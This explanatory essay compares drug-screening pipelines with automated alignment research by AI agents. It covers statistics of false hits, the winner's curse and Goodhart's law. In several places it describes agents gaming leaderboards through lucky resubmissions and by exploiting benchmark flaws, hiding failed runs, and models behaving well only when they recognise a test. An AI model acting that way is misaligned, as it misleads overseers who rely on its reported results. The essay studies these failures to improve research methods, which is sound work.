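# Lessons from high-throughput drug screening for AI-automated alignment research

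## How a drug screen works, and how AI agents run safety experiments

High-throughput screening is a method of finding starting points for new medicines. Robots run one quick laboratory test on very large numbers of chemical compounds, and chemists then study the few that respond. *High throughput screening (HTS) strategies in drug discovery* (Dong, 2024) traces the method to Pfizer's laboratory in Nagoya, Japan, where staff working by hand could test at most 200 samples a week. An automation project that began there in 1984 raised the figure to 10,000 a week by 1990. Large companies now run screens of more than a million compounds.

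Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and test whether they do. A typical project starts with an unwanted behavior in a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot), such as telling users what they want to hear. A researcher thinks of a way to train the behavior out, tries it, and measures the change. AI systems called research agents can now do most of these steps, proposing ideas, running experiments and reporting results with little human help.

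In both fields, a cheap test sorts many candidates, and slower, more expensive checks determine which ones to believe. *Building AI Research Fleets* (Ben Goldhaber and Jesse Hoogland, January 2025) pointed to drug discovery as a model for automated safety research when agents still led hardly any research. According to Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors. By the company's figures, reported in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, its model Claude led 26% of AI research and development inside Anthropic in August 2026, up from 1% in March. "Led" here roughly means that the AI did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

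The 26% is an estimate that Claude helped to make. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) says Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how each kind of task was done, and had a separate Claude model assign the level of automation. The figure covers all AI development, of which safety is a small part. KSL puts safety work at about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July, and at 12% of the computing used for research that AI itself carried out.

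### One compound's path to the clinic

A screen begins with a target, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that genetic or biochemical evidence links to a disease (*Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*). In cystic fibrosis the target is CFTR, a channel that lets chloride pass through the membrane of cells in the airways and elsewhere. In some patients, a mutation called G551D leaves the channel in place but mostly shut. Vertex Pharmaceuticals looked for a compound that would keep it open more of the time and found ivacaftor.

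Vertex could not try its compounds on patients' lungs, so it needed an assay, a test that scores each candidate. According to *Transcriptomic and Proteostasis Networks of CFTR*, the company used mouse connective-tissue cells that carried a faulty human CFTR, and kept them at 27 °C so that the protein would reach the cell surface. These cells had the Phe508del mutation, but the first patients to receive the drug would have a different one. An assay is nearly always a stand-in like this, and how much it differs from the disease matters a great deal later on.

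The next component is the library, the collection of compounds to test. *Targeted therapies to improve CFTR function in cystic fibrosis* puts Vertex's library at nearly 230,000 compounds, while *Human Primary Epithelial Cell Models* puts it at 280,000. Robots dispense a library into plastic plates. Early plates had 96 small wells, and plates now usually have 384 or 1,536, according to *Patient-derived stem cells*. Some wells on each plate hold controls instead of test compounds. A positive control is a substance already known to work, and a negative control is usually just the solvent. If the two give similar readings, the results from the whole plate are useless.

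Screeners express the separation between the controls as a number called Z′:

Z′ = 1 − 3 × (SD of positive controls + SD of negative controls) ÷ (distance between their averages)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of scatter. A perfect assay scores 1, and an assay scores 0 when the scatter of the controls fills the whole gap between them. *Rescue of mutant gonadotropin-releasing hormone receptor function independent of cognate receptor activity* reports a Z′ of about 0.8 throughout a screen of 646,275 compounds. Rockefeller University's *Preparing for High-Throughput Screening* advises laboratories to run a small pilot first, on the same robots and in the same order as the full screen, and to decide what will count as a hit before finding any.

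A hit is a candidate whose first score passes the threshold for further study. Researchers have to choose a threshold that suits both the noise in the assay and the number of compounds the laboratory can follow up. In the 646,275-compound screen, which tested each compound once, 4,820 passed, or 0.75%. *High-throughput screening identifies inhibitors of DUX4-induced myoblast toxicity*, a search for compounds that protect muscle cells from a toxic protein, set its threshold about three standard deviations above the average of the controls. Of some 43,000 compounds, 1,280 passed. About 1% of inactive compounds were expected to pass by chance, which would be roughly 430 false hits.

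On retesting, slightly under half of the 1,280 compounds still showed activity. More than 640 did not, well above the number implied by the estimate of chance. Losses like this are ordinary. *Discovery of small molecule inhibitors that effectively disrupt IQGAP1-Cdc42 interaction*, a search for compounds against breast cancer cells, screened about 78,500 compounds and found 439 hits, of which 198 (45%) were confirmed on retesting.

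That second round also varied the dose, from 38 micromolar down to 50 nanomolar in seven steps. Plotting effect against concentration gives a dose-response curve. A compound that truly acts on the target should have a stronger effect as its concentration rises, up to a ceiling. The curve also shows how little of the compound is needed to produce an effect.

Some false hits, usually called artefacts, survive all of this because they distort the assay's result in the same way every time. *Identification of Novel Trypanosoma cruzi Proteasome Inhibitors* describes a search for compounds that block an enzyme complex in the parasite that causes Chagas disease. The assay measured the enzyme's activity as light from luciferase, the protein that makes fireflies glow, so a compound that blocked luciferase would dim the light just as a real hit would. The team therefore added a counter-screen, a test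 designed to catch compounds that interfere with the measurement. Of 372 hits from 18,098 compounds, 180 passed both the repeat test and the counter-screen, and 163 of those were still active in the main assay at a range of doses. Laboratories may also add an orthogonal test, which measures the same effect by a different principle.

Choosing which hits to pursue also takes judgement. In *Industrial scale high-throughput screening delivers multiple fast acting macrofilaricides*, a search for drugs against parasitic worms, chemists from AstraZeneca and an academic consortium removed hits they distrusted from experience, including "frequent hitters" that turn up in screen after screen. After another round of testing, they took 57 clusters of related compounds forward.

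The remaining compounds are still far from being medicines. *Past, Present, and Future Perspectives on Computer-Aided Drug Design Methodologies* describes a typical hit as active at micromolar concentrations and not very selective. Chemists alter the molecule until they have a lead, which works at nanomolar concentrations (about a thousand times lower) and has little effect on other proteins. The molecule may change greatly in the process. The cancer drug ivosidenib began as a screening hit, which chemists turned into AG-5198. Dong reports that the body metabolized AG-5198 too quickly, so they had to redesign it again.

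Researchers then study the compound in cells and animals to learn how it behaves in a living system and what dose is harmful. Ivacaftor increased chloride transport in airway cells with the G551D mutation. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, a company must then apply to regulators before it gives a new compound to people, and human testing has three phases, the first of which usually involves healthy volunteers. In trials of ivacaftor, the volume of air that patients with G551D could force out in one second rose by 10% on average, and American regulators approved the drug in 2012. Few compounds get this far. Dong shows a textbook funnel that narrows from more than 5,000 compounds to 250, then 5, then 1. Even among drugs that enter human trials, only about 14% win approval, according to a 2019 analysis cited in *A.I. for drug discovery*,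 from Washington University in St. Louis.

### One idea's path through an automated project

Anthropic calls its research agents for alignment work automated alignment researchers, or AARs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had such agents try to mitigate ten unwanted behaviours, one at a time, in Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that anyone can download. One behaviour was sycophancy, which they define as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.

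People supplied the question and the means of measuring it. The benchmark serves as the assay. It is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, so researchers can compare models. Chen and colleagues gave their agents three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, says that designing such measures is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research. He expects agents to take over the rest of the experimental work sooner, because benchmark designers have no score for judging whether a new benchmark is good.

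Five agents then work in parallel on the same behaviour. Each reads a survey of earlier research and a shared leaderboard of results, ranks a few possible training methods, and writes up its top choice as a short paper. The system freezes that paper before training starts so that the agent cannot change its reasons after seeing the result. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals were variants of having the model write non-sycophantic answers and then training it on them. A separate AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules, for example by using material from the benchmarks.

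Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a model, and in this study it took about 30 minutes on one processor. Parts of the process are random, such as the order of the training examples, and a number called the random seed fixes these random choices. The same method with a different seed produces a slightly different model and score, much as one compound gives slightly different readings in two wells. When Chen and colleagues tested ideas from human researchers for comparison, they ran each one with three seeds.

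The score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 70% on a benchmark has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The evaluator combines these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them, so a method that brings no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall. The evaluator also disqualifies any method that makes the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. The result goes on the leaderboard, and the agents keep trying for up to 48 hours. The evaluator scored roughly 150 methods for each behaviour.

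The leading methods are then tested on a held-out benchmark, which the agents have never seen. Chen and colleagues used this benchmark to choose which method to carry forward, so they needed another check on the chosen method. For this they used Petri, a tool that stages open-ended conversations to provoke bad behaviour. They also applied the method to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The last step would be use in a production model that the public relies on, and the study came close to it. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the research agent, tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. But the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released had gone through the company's own alignment training. The agent in this experiment was also working to improve the model's Petri score, so Petri, which had been the independent check on the small models, became the assay itself.

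### The two pipelines side by side

| Drug screen | Automated alignment project | Counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Target, such as the CFTR channel | Behaviour to correct, such as sycophancy | Yes |
| Assay | Benchmark | Yes |
| Library of about 18,000 to 1.8 million compounds, complete before the start | About 150 training methods per behaviour, which agents devise as they go | Partial |
| Positive and negative controls on the plates | The untrained model as negative control; a theoretical perfect score in place of a positive one | Partial |
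| First test, usually once per compound | One training run and its score | Yes |
| Threshold, which roughly 0.2% to 3% of compounds pass | Rank on the leaderboard | Partial |
| Repeat test, which about half the hits pass | New runs with other random seeds | Yes, if researchers choose to do them |
| Dose-response curve | No standard step | **None** |
| Counter-screen | Checks for needless refusals and for awareness of being under test | Partial |
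| Orthogonal test | Open-ended audit, such as Petri | Partial |
| Redesign of a hit into a lead | Hill-climbing: repeated changes to a method to raise its score | Yes, but from the first day |
| Cell and animal studies | The same method on a larger model | Partial |
| Application to regulators | No equivalent for a training method | **None** |
| Clinical trial | No equivalent | **None** |

*Disruption of NOTCH signaling by a small molecule inhibitor* is the source of the upper figures for library size. It reports a screen of 1.78 million compounds at Sanofi, 1% of which were hits. A run of 150 methods is far smaller, and it also searches differently. In a drug screen, the choice of which compound to test doesn't depend on the results for the others, whereas an agent reads the leaderboard before proposing its next method. The agents' work is therefore closer to the redesign stage, where chemists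 change a molecule, test it and change it again, and a flaw in the benchmark can influence every later proposal.

Repeat tests also have different effects in drug screens and on leaderboards. In a screen, researchers retest compounds to rule some of them out. On a leaderboard that rewards the highest score, an agent can only gain by resubmitting an unchanged method, and Chen and colleagues classed doing this in the hope of a lucky score as cheating.

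The counter-screen has a good match in AI safety experiments. A model that refuses every request will score well on a benchmark of harmful requests, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. Both results would be artefacts in the chemist's sense, because repeating the benchmark would reproduce them. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased either tendency. Researchers could also easily borrow the dose-response curve by training on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and checking whether the improvement grows.

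Alignment research has no equivalent of the clinical trial. Ivacaftor's score in mouse cells mattered only because patients later breathed better, which the trials measured directly. The corresponding outcome for an AI system would be how it behaves over months of real use, including in situations nobody thought to test. Some of the failures that worry researchers most are too rare to show up in a study of practical size, or too harmful to wait for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in use, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Releasing a model produces reports of what goes wrong, but there is no comparison group or agreed outcome to measure. A drug company can eventually check which of its assays picked compounds that helped patients, but alignment researchers have no comparable record to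 correct their benchmarks against.

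## What probability theory predicts when many ideas are tested

Most hits from a large search can be false even when the test is a good one. The proportion that are real depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of candidates that are sound before anyone tests them, the power is the chance that a sound candidate passes the test, and the error rate is the chance that an unsound candidate passes. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used these quantities to estimate how far readers can trust medical studies. The same arithmetic applies to compounds and to training methods:

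share of hits that are real = (base rate × power) ÷ (base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × error rate)

Suppose research agents test 10,000 ideas for making a model safer, and 1% of the ideas are sound. If the test has a power of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, 80 of the 100 sound ideas pass, along with 495 of the 9,900 unsound ones. Of the 575 ideas that pass, 14% are sound.

The 5% error rate is the share of unsound ideas that pass the test, not the share of hits that are false, and there are 99 unsound ideas for every sound one. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, put the rule in terms of odds, which makes it quicker to use. The odds after a pass are the odds before it, multiplied by power and divided by the error rate. Here the multiplier is 80 ÷ 5 = 16, so a pass turns odds of 1 to 99 into 16 to 99. With this test, a hit is more likely real than false only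 if more than one idea in 17 was sound to begin with.

Some improvements raise the share of hits that are real much more than others. Raising the power to 100% would lift it only from 14% to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would lift it to 45%, and starting from a pool in which 10% of ideas are sound would lift it to 64%.

The formula does not include the number of ideas tested. A hundred ideas from the same pool would give about six hits, and on average 14% of them would again be real. Testing more ideas does harm indirectly, when it brings in weaker candidates, produces more hits than anyone can check, or makes it easier to report the best of many attempts.

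Statisticians have disputed Ioannidis's conclusion that most published findings are false. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but objected that his model gives far too little weight to the evidence in each study. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any error rate, so a reader can enter a much stricter one for a stronger result. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes two other complaints, that he assumed pessimistic base rates and that he treated every hypothesis as simply true or false. Both matter for AI research, because nobody knows what share of agents' ideas are sound, and because a training method may help a little or a lot. "Sound" therefore has to mean an improvement of some chosen size.

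### Repeating the test

The simplest remedy for chance errors is to test the hits again. If the repeat is independent of the original test, 64 of the 80 real hits (80%) and about 25 of the 495 false hits (5%) pass, so 72% of the surviving hits are real. A third test would raise that to 98%, but the project would have lost almost half of its sound ideas.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, worked out the general case, in which r out of n studies succeed. They also cited a survey of links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied three or more times held up consistently. Their calculation assumes that the studies are independent and unbiased, and they warned that repeating weak studies leaves reliability low.

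Artefacts violate the independence assumption. Suppose that 200 of the 495 false hits come from a flaw in the assay and pass every time. The other 295 are chance errors, and about 15 of them pass the repeat. Of the about 279 hits that remain, 64 (23%) are real.

| Tests passed | Real hits left | False hits left, all due to chance | Share real | False hits left, with 200 artefacts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
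| One | 80 | 495 | 14% | 495 | 14% |
| Two | 64 | 25 | 72% | 215 | 23% |
| Three | 51 | 1 | 98% | 201 | 20% |

With artefacts present, the third test lowers the share of hits that are real. It removes 13 real hits and only 14 false ones, because nearly all the remaining false hits are artefacts, which pass again. Even a repeat test that passed every real hit and no chance errors would leave 80 real hits and 200 artefacts. Ioannidis derived a similar limit in his 2007 reply on how far reducing other errors can raise reliability when bias produces some of the hits.

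An orthogonal test can get past this ceiling. If the artefacts have only the usual 5% chance of passing it, the share of real hits goes back to 72%. In the firefly-protein assay for Chagas disease, a compound that dimmed the light would do so in every repeat, so the team needed a counter-screen to catch it. Similarly, a model that refuses everything will score well with every random seed on an alignment benchmark that rewards refusal, but testing it on harmless requests will reveal the problem.

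### Weaker ideas later in the search

The example so far gives every idea the same 1% chance of being sound. A sensible researcher tries the most promising ideas first, so the base rate usually falls as the search goes on. Suppose the most promising 1,000 ideas include 50 sound ones and the next 9,000 include another 50. The total is still 100 sound ideas in 10,000, but the base rate is 5% in the first batch and about 0.6% in the second. Now suppose the agents go on to test 100,000 ideas in total, and only one in 1,000 of the additional ideas is sound.

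| Ideas tested | Sound ideas among them | Real hits | False hits | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 50 | 40 | 448 | 8% |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 90 | 72 | 4,496 | 2% |

The last batch produces more real hits than either of the others, which could justify the search if checking hits took no effort. But it also produces about 4,500 false ones. If the researchers combine all three batches, 3% of the hits are real, and the good early hits are hard to find among the rest.

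Ioannidis gives a more extreme example from genetics. A team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of them truly have one. With a power of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, a significant result raises the chance that a variant's link is real about 12-fold, from 0.01% to 0.12%. If bias turns a tenth of the would-be negative results into positive ones, the chance after a significant result is only 0.044%. Geneticists in this position need a far stricter significance threshold, a better shortlist of variants, or both.

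The base rate need not fall in an automated alignment project, because agents can learn from earlier results. But they may only be getting better at the benchmark. They may also propose many versions of the same idea. In the sycophancy experiment by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the proposals were variants of one approach. If a hundred hits depend on the same flaw, they amount to roughly one false hit. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) point out in *Phantom Evidence* that successes with a common shortcut or source of contamination are correlated, so each new one adds less evidence than the one before.

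### Corrections for many tests

If a researcher tests 20 worthless ideas at an error rate of 5%, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statisticians call this chance of at least one false hit the family-wise error rate. The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 10,000 tests and a family-wise rate of 5%, each idea would need to pass at an error rate of 0.0005%. A threshold this strict also rejects most of the sound ideas.

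Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that in many problems false findings do little harm if they are a small share of the total. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no findings. One of their examples was screening chemicals for drug development, where a laboratory wants as many candidates as possible, but too many false leads would overload the next round of tests.

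Their procedure works on p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the idea had no effect, so a small p-value is stronger evidence against "no effect". The steps are:

1. Choose the FDR to allow, such as 5%.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them.
3. Give each one a limit equal to its rank, divided by the number of tests and multiplied by the allowed FDR.
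4. Start from the largest p-value and work down until one is at or below its limit.
5. Accept that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied it to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients, which had compared 15 outcomes. Nine of the 15 p-values were below 0.05. The six smallest show where the methods differ:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Accepted by |
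|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | Both |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 | Both |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 | Both |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 | Benjamini–Hochberg only |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 | Neither |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0033 | 0.0200 | Neither |

Without correction, nine differences in the trial would have counted as significant. Bonferroni leaves three, all about allergic reactions and bleeding. Benjamini–Hochberg adds a fourth, a reduction in deaths, which is the result doctors would care about most.

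The limits come from an estimate of how many results would pass by chance. If all 15 ideas were worthless and the threshold were 0.0095, about 15 × 0.0095 = 0.14 of them would pass. Four results passed, so the estimated share of false ones is at most 0.14 ÷ 4, or about 4%. If the threshold were raised to the ninth p-value, 0.0459, nine results would pass and the same estimate would be 15 × 0.0459 ÷ 9, or about 8%, which is above the allowed 5%.

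If the scores in the example of 10,000 ideas follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, a correction that holds the FDR to 5% would accept only about seven of the 100 sound ideas and hardly any unsound ones. An FDR of 50% would accept about 45 sound ideas and 44 unsound ones. The looser setting is probably better for a first screen that is followed by a good second test. Someone who meant to act on the hits directly would need the stricter setting, or a test that bases each score on more data.

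### Trials that nobody counted

Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the researcher knows the full list of hypotheses in advance, and every threshold in their procedure depends on the number of tests. If an agent tries 20 worthless variants and reports only the best, with a p-value of 0.03, a reader who sees one test will accept it. The chance that at least one of 20 such variants would do that well is 46%. The reader can't tell from the p-value that the agent tried 19 other variants, and no formula can correct for them if nobody recorded the number of tests.

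Repeated runs cause the same trouble. Suppose an agent trains each of the 10,000 ideas with ten different random seeds and reports any idea that passes at least once. Nearly all the sound ideas will pass, but so will 40% of the unsound ones, giving about 100 real hits and 3,970 false ones. The share of hits that are real falls from 14% to 2.5%. If the agent requires at least two passes out of ten, the share is about 10%. A report that mentions two passes but omits the eight failures would look like the independent repeat described above, for which the share was 72%.

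Kamitani and Shirakawa put this into a general formula. Write *e* for the chance that an unsound idea looks convincing in one analysis, and *m* for the effective number of independent analyses behind the reported result. Then:

chance that an unsound idea looks convincing = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*m*

With *e* at 5%, 14 analyses raise the chance that an unsound idea looks convincing at least once to just above one half. As that chance approaches the chance that a sound idea looks convincing, a hit becomes weaker evidence that an idea is sound. When the two chances are equal, the share of sound ideas among hits equals the base rate, just as it would without testing.

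Their formula also allows for leakage, in which the candidate gains information about the right answers that it should not have. In AI research this can happen when benchmark questions get into the training data. If one unsound idea in ten benefits from a leak, and the leak lets it pass 90% of the time, the average error rate for a single test rises from 5% to 13.5%. In the 10,000-idea example, the share of real hits would then fall from 14% to 6%. Correcting for the number of tests can deal with selection if someone has counted the tests, but leakage requires an independent check on material that the agent could not have used. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative AI makes both problems easy to produce, since it can try a great many variants and may already have absorbed the test material.

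Counting tests is difficult because an agent may stop a run that looks poor, switch to a different measure, or drop some of the data after looking at the result, and each choice is another opportunity for a good result to arise by chance. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) describes the missing experiments that could have refuted a claim as a "vast negative space" around it, and warns that agents can produce publishable claims faster than science can verify them. Statistical measures called e-values allow testing to continue without fixing the number of tests in advance, but they are also misleading if the failed attempts are missing from the record.

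Running many tests is not bad in itself. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* defends running many analyses of medical data at once, using one fixed design and a set of control questions with known answers. It argues that freedom to customise each study is a main cause of irreproducible results, and that a fixed procedure removes much of that freedom. This argument suits AI agents well because a computer can log every run automatically, but it holds only if the agent cannot run experiments outside the log.

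### The winner's curse

The top score on a leaderboard will, on average, overstate the quality of the method that earned it, even when every trial is on record and no individual score is biased. The method ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its errors happened to be favourable. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions, in which the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize. In an auction experiment, *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* found that the effect grew with the number of bidders and with uncertainty about the prize's value.

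Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens whenever someone picks the best of several uncertain estimates. In their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

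The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, it averages 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart, while the probability of picking the right option rises from 73% to 98%. (The original paper gave average disappointments of 0.22 and zero because of a simulation error.) The curse is therefore worst for a leaderboard of methods that are almost equally good, where the order at the top is mostly luck.

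Chance inflates the best score more as more methods are tested. If all the methods are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, the best of ten will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. The increase is slow, but an agent that keeps testing methods can still reach an impressive score without finding a better method.

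One remedy is to pull every score toward the average, and the noisier ones further. Statisticians do this with hierarchical Bayesian models, which use the whole group of scores to estimate how much of the variation is real. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, Smith and Winkler recommended such a model, as did a similar paper a year after theirs. Another remedy is to test the winner again on new data. The new score is free of the luck that put the method on top, as long as nobody uses it to choose between methods, as Chen and colleagues did with their held-out benchmark.

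Retesting the winning idea on the same benchmark corrects only for luck in its first score. If the benchmark also rewards the wrong thing, the idea will score well again for the same bad reason.

### Better tests or more tests

Scannell and Bosley (2016) asked in *When Quality Beats Quantity* how much a test's quality matters compared with the number of candidates tested. They wanted to explain Eroom's law, the long decline in new drugs per dollar of research even as screening became much cheaper. In their model, every candidate has a test score and a true outcome, such as success in patients, and the test's predictive validity is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 1 the test ranks candidates perfectly, and at 0 its ranking is worthless.

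Laboratories keep the candidates that score above a threshold, and a candidate succeeds if its true outcome is above a second threshold. Scannell and Bosley assumed that scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, and calculated the share of selected candidates that would succeed. They did this for a search in which 1 in 100 candidates could succeed and for another in which 1 in 100,000 could.

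Across much of the range, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates, and in some cases it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number tested. When the correlation was very low, testing more candidates barely helped. They suspect that many drug researchers would regard a change of 0.1 as indistinguishable from noise, if they could measure it at all.

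A simpler version of the model gives the expected quality of the winner directly. Measure both scores and true quality in standard deviations from their averages. Then:

expected quality of the winner = correlation × expected top score

| Number of tests | Expected top score | Winner's quality, correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
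| 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

If a team runs 100 tests with a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected quality is 1.3. Running 10,000 tests instead would raise it to 1.9, while keeping to 100 tests and improving the correlation to 0.8 would raise it to 2.0. Reaching 2.0 at a correlation of 0.5 would take about 20,000 tests. At a correlation of 0.2, even a million tests give a worse winner than 100 tests at 0.5.

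The table also shows that running more tests helps more when the tests are better. Going from 100 tests to 10,000 adds 1.1 to the winner's quality when the correlation is 0.8, but only 0.3 when it is 0.2. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says that quality plus quantity is the best combination, and that giving AI data from poor biological models produces wrong answers faster.

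Averaging several runs of each method can improve a benchmark's correlation with good behaviour in real use. Suppose that correlation would be 0.6 if the scores had no random noise. If half the variation in single-run scores is noise, the actual correlation is 0.42. Averaging four runs raises it to 0.54, but no number of runs can raise it above 0.6. To go higher, researchers have to change the benchmark. Scannell and Bosley also treat noise and validity as separate problems, because larger samples make a test more consistent but don't ensure that it measures the right thing.

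They also modelled tests in sequence. When the top tenth of candidates passed each test, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one real success for every 14 candidates screened. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 needed 33 candidates per success, and three with correlations of 0.6 needed 70. The single test also selected a higher proportion of real successes.

Adding a test can reduce the share of real successes among the candidates that pass if the new test agrees closely with the earlier one but is only weakly related to the true outcome. An alignment team that supplements its benchmark with a very similar one could make this mistake, and the agreement between the two would look like confirmation. Tests that measure different things are more useful, which is why counter-screens work, but fewer candidates will pass them all.

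Nobody can measure predictive validity well until the true outcomes are known. Scannell and Bosley concede that estimates for new areas of medicine will be educated guesses at best. They recommend comparing tests on diseases for which approved drugs already exist, but alignment researchers have no such set of proven successes.

### When errors have heavy tails

The normal model implies that more testing always helps at least a little, but this depends on how often the test makes very large errors. An error of ten standard deviations is practically impossible under a normal distribution. Extreme errors are far more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

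Testing more methods can lead to a worse choice if the benchmark has a rare exploitable flaw. Suppose, in the normal model with a correlation of 0.5, that one method in 1,000 happens to exploit a flaw that adds ten standard deviations to its score without changing its quality. A search of 100 methods will probably not include one that exploits the flaw, and the winner's expected quality is 1.1. In a search of 1,000, the winner is more likely than not to exploit the flaw, and its expected quality drops to 0.7. In a search of 10,000, about ten methods will exploit the flaw, and the highest-scoring of these wins, with an expected quality of just under 0.8.

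In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as the sum of true quality and an independent error, and prove how the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the quality, the average quality falls back to that of an unselected candidate, because nearly every extreme score comes from a huge error and is almost no evidence of quality. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality rises without limit.

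El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that stricter selection can become harmful well before it is extreme. In one of their models, quality has an upper limit and errors follow a heavy-tailed power law. Average quality first rises as selection becomes stricter, then falls back to its starting level. The rough stopping rule they derive implies that, with a correlation of 0.9 between score and quality, selecting fewer than about the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

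El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user, with a measure that underestimates how addictive the content is. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, which would be excellent in the normal model. Out of 100,000 versions, the one with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. They say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a measure can correlate well with the true goal overall and still give its highest score to a version that does far worse than the best one.

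Heavy tails can also help the search. If a few ideas are so much better than the rest that quality has a heavier tail than the error, a very high score is a good sign and more search is still worthwhile. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this case benign and distinguishes it from cases where further optimisation is useless or harmful.

Kwa and colleagues checked two reward models, which are AI systems that score a language model's answers during training. They examined the scores for up to 30,000 pieces of random text and 16,000 texts written by another model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, although one was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors also had light tails, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers could see only the scores.

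Selection can fail even when errors have light tails, if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scores of mediocre candidates have normally distributed errors, while the scores of very good and very bad candidates are exact. The highest scores then go to mediocre candidates with lucky errors, and strict selection again achieves nothing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studied errors that depend on the true goal in other ways, and in one case the goal fell faster when the error had a lighter tail. In alignment research, errors seem unlikely to be independent of quality, because a method that makes a model evasive, or better at recognising a test, may raise its score while lowering its true quality.

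Most benchmarks have a top score of 100%, so errors in the score can't be unlimited. Kwa and colleagues say that a limit like this can prevent the catastrophic result in the kind of training they studied. The limit helps less on a leaderboard, where only the order matters. A method that scores 99% by exploiting a flaw in the benchmark will rank above a method that scores 80% without exploiting it. Researchers would need to know the true quality of the highest-scoring methods to find out how often this happens.

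## Laboratory experiments on false hits in drug screens

Chemists can find out why a hit scored high by taking it out of the screen and studying how it works. In the 2000s, several laboratories did this for whole lists of hits. In one large screen, nearly all the false hits had a single physical cause, which the usual measure of assay quality can't detect.

### What the Z′-factor measures

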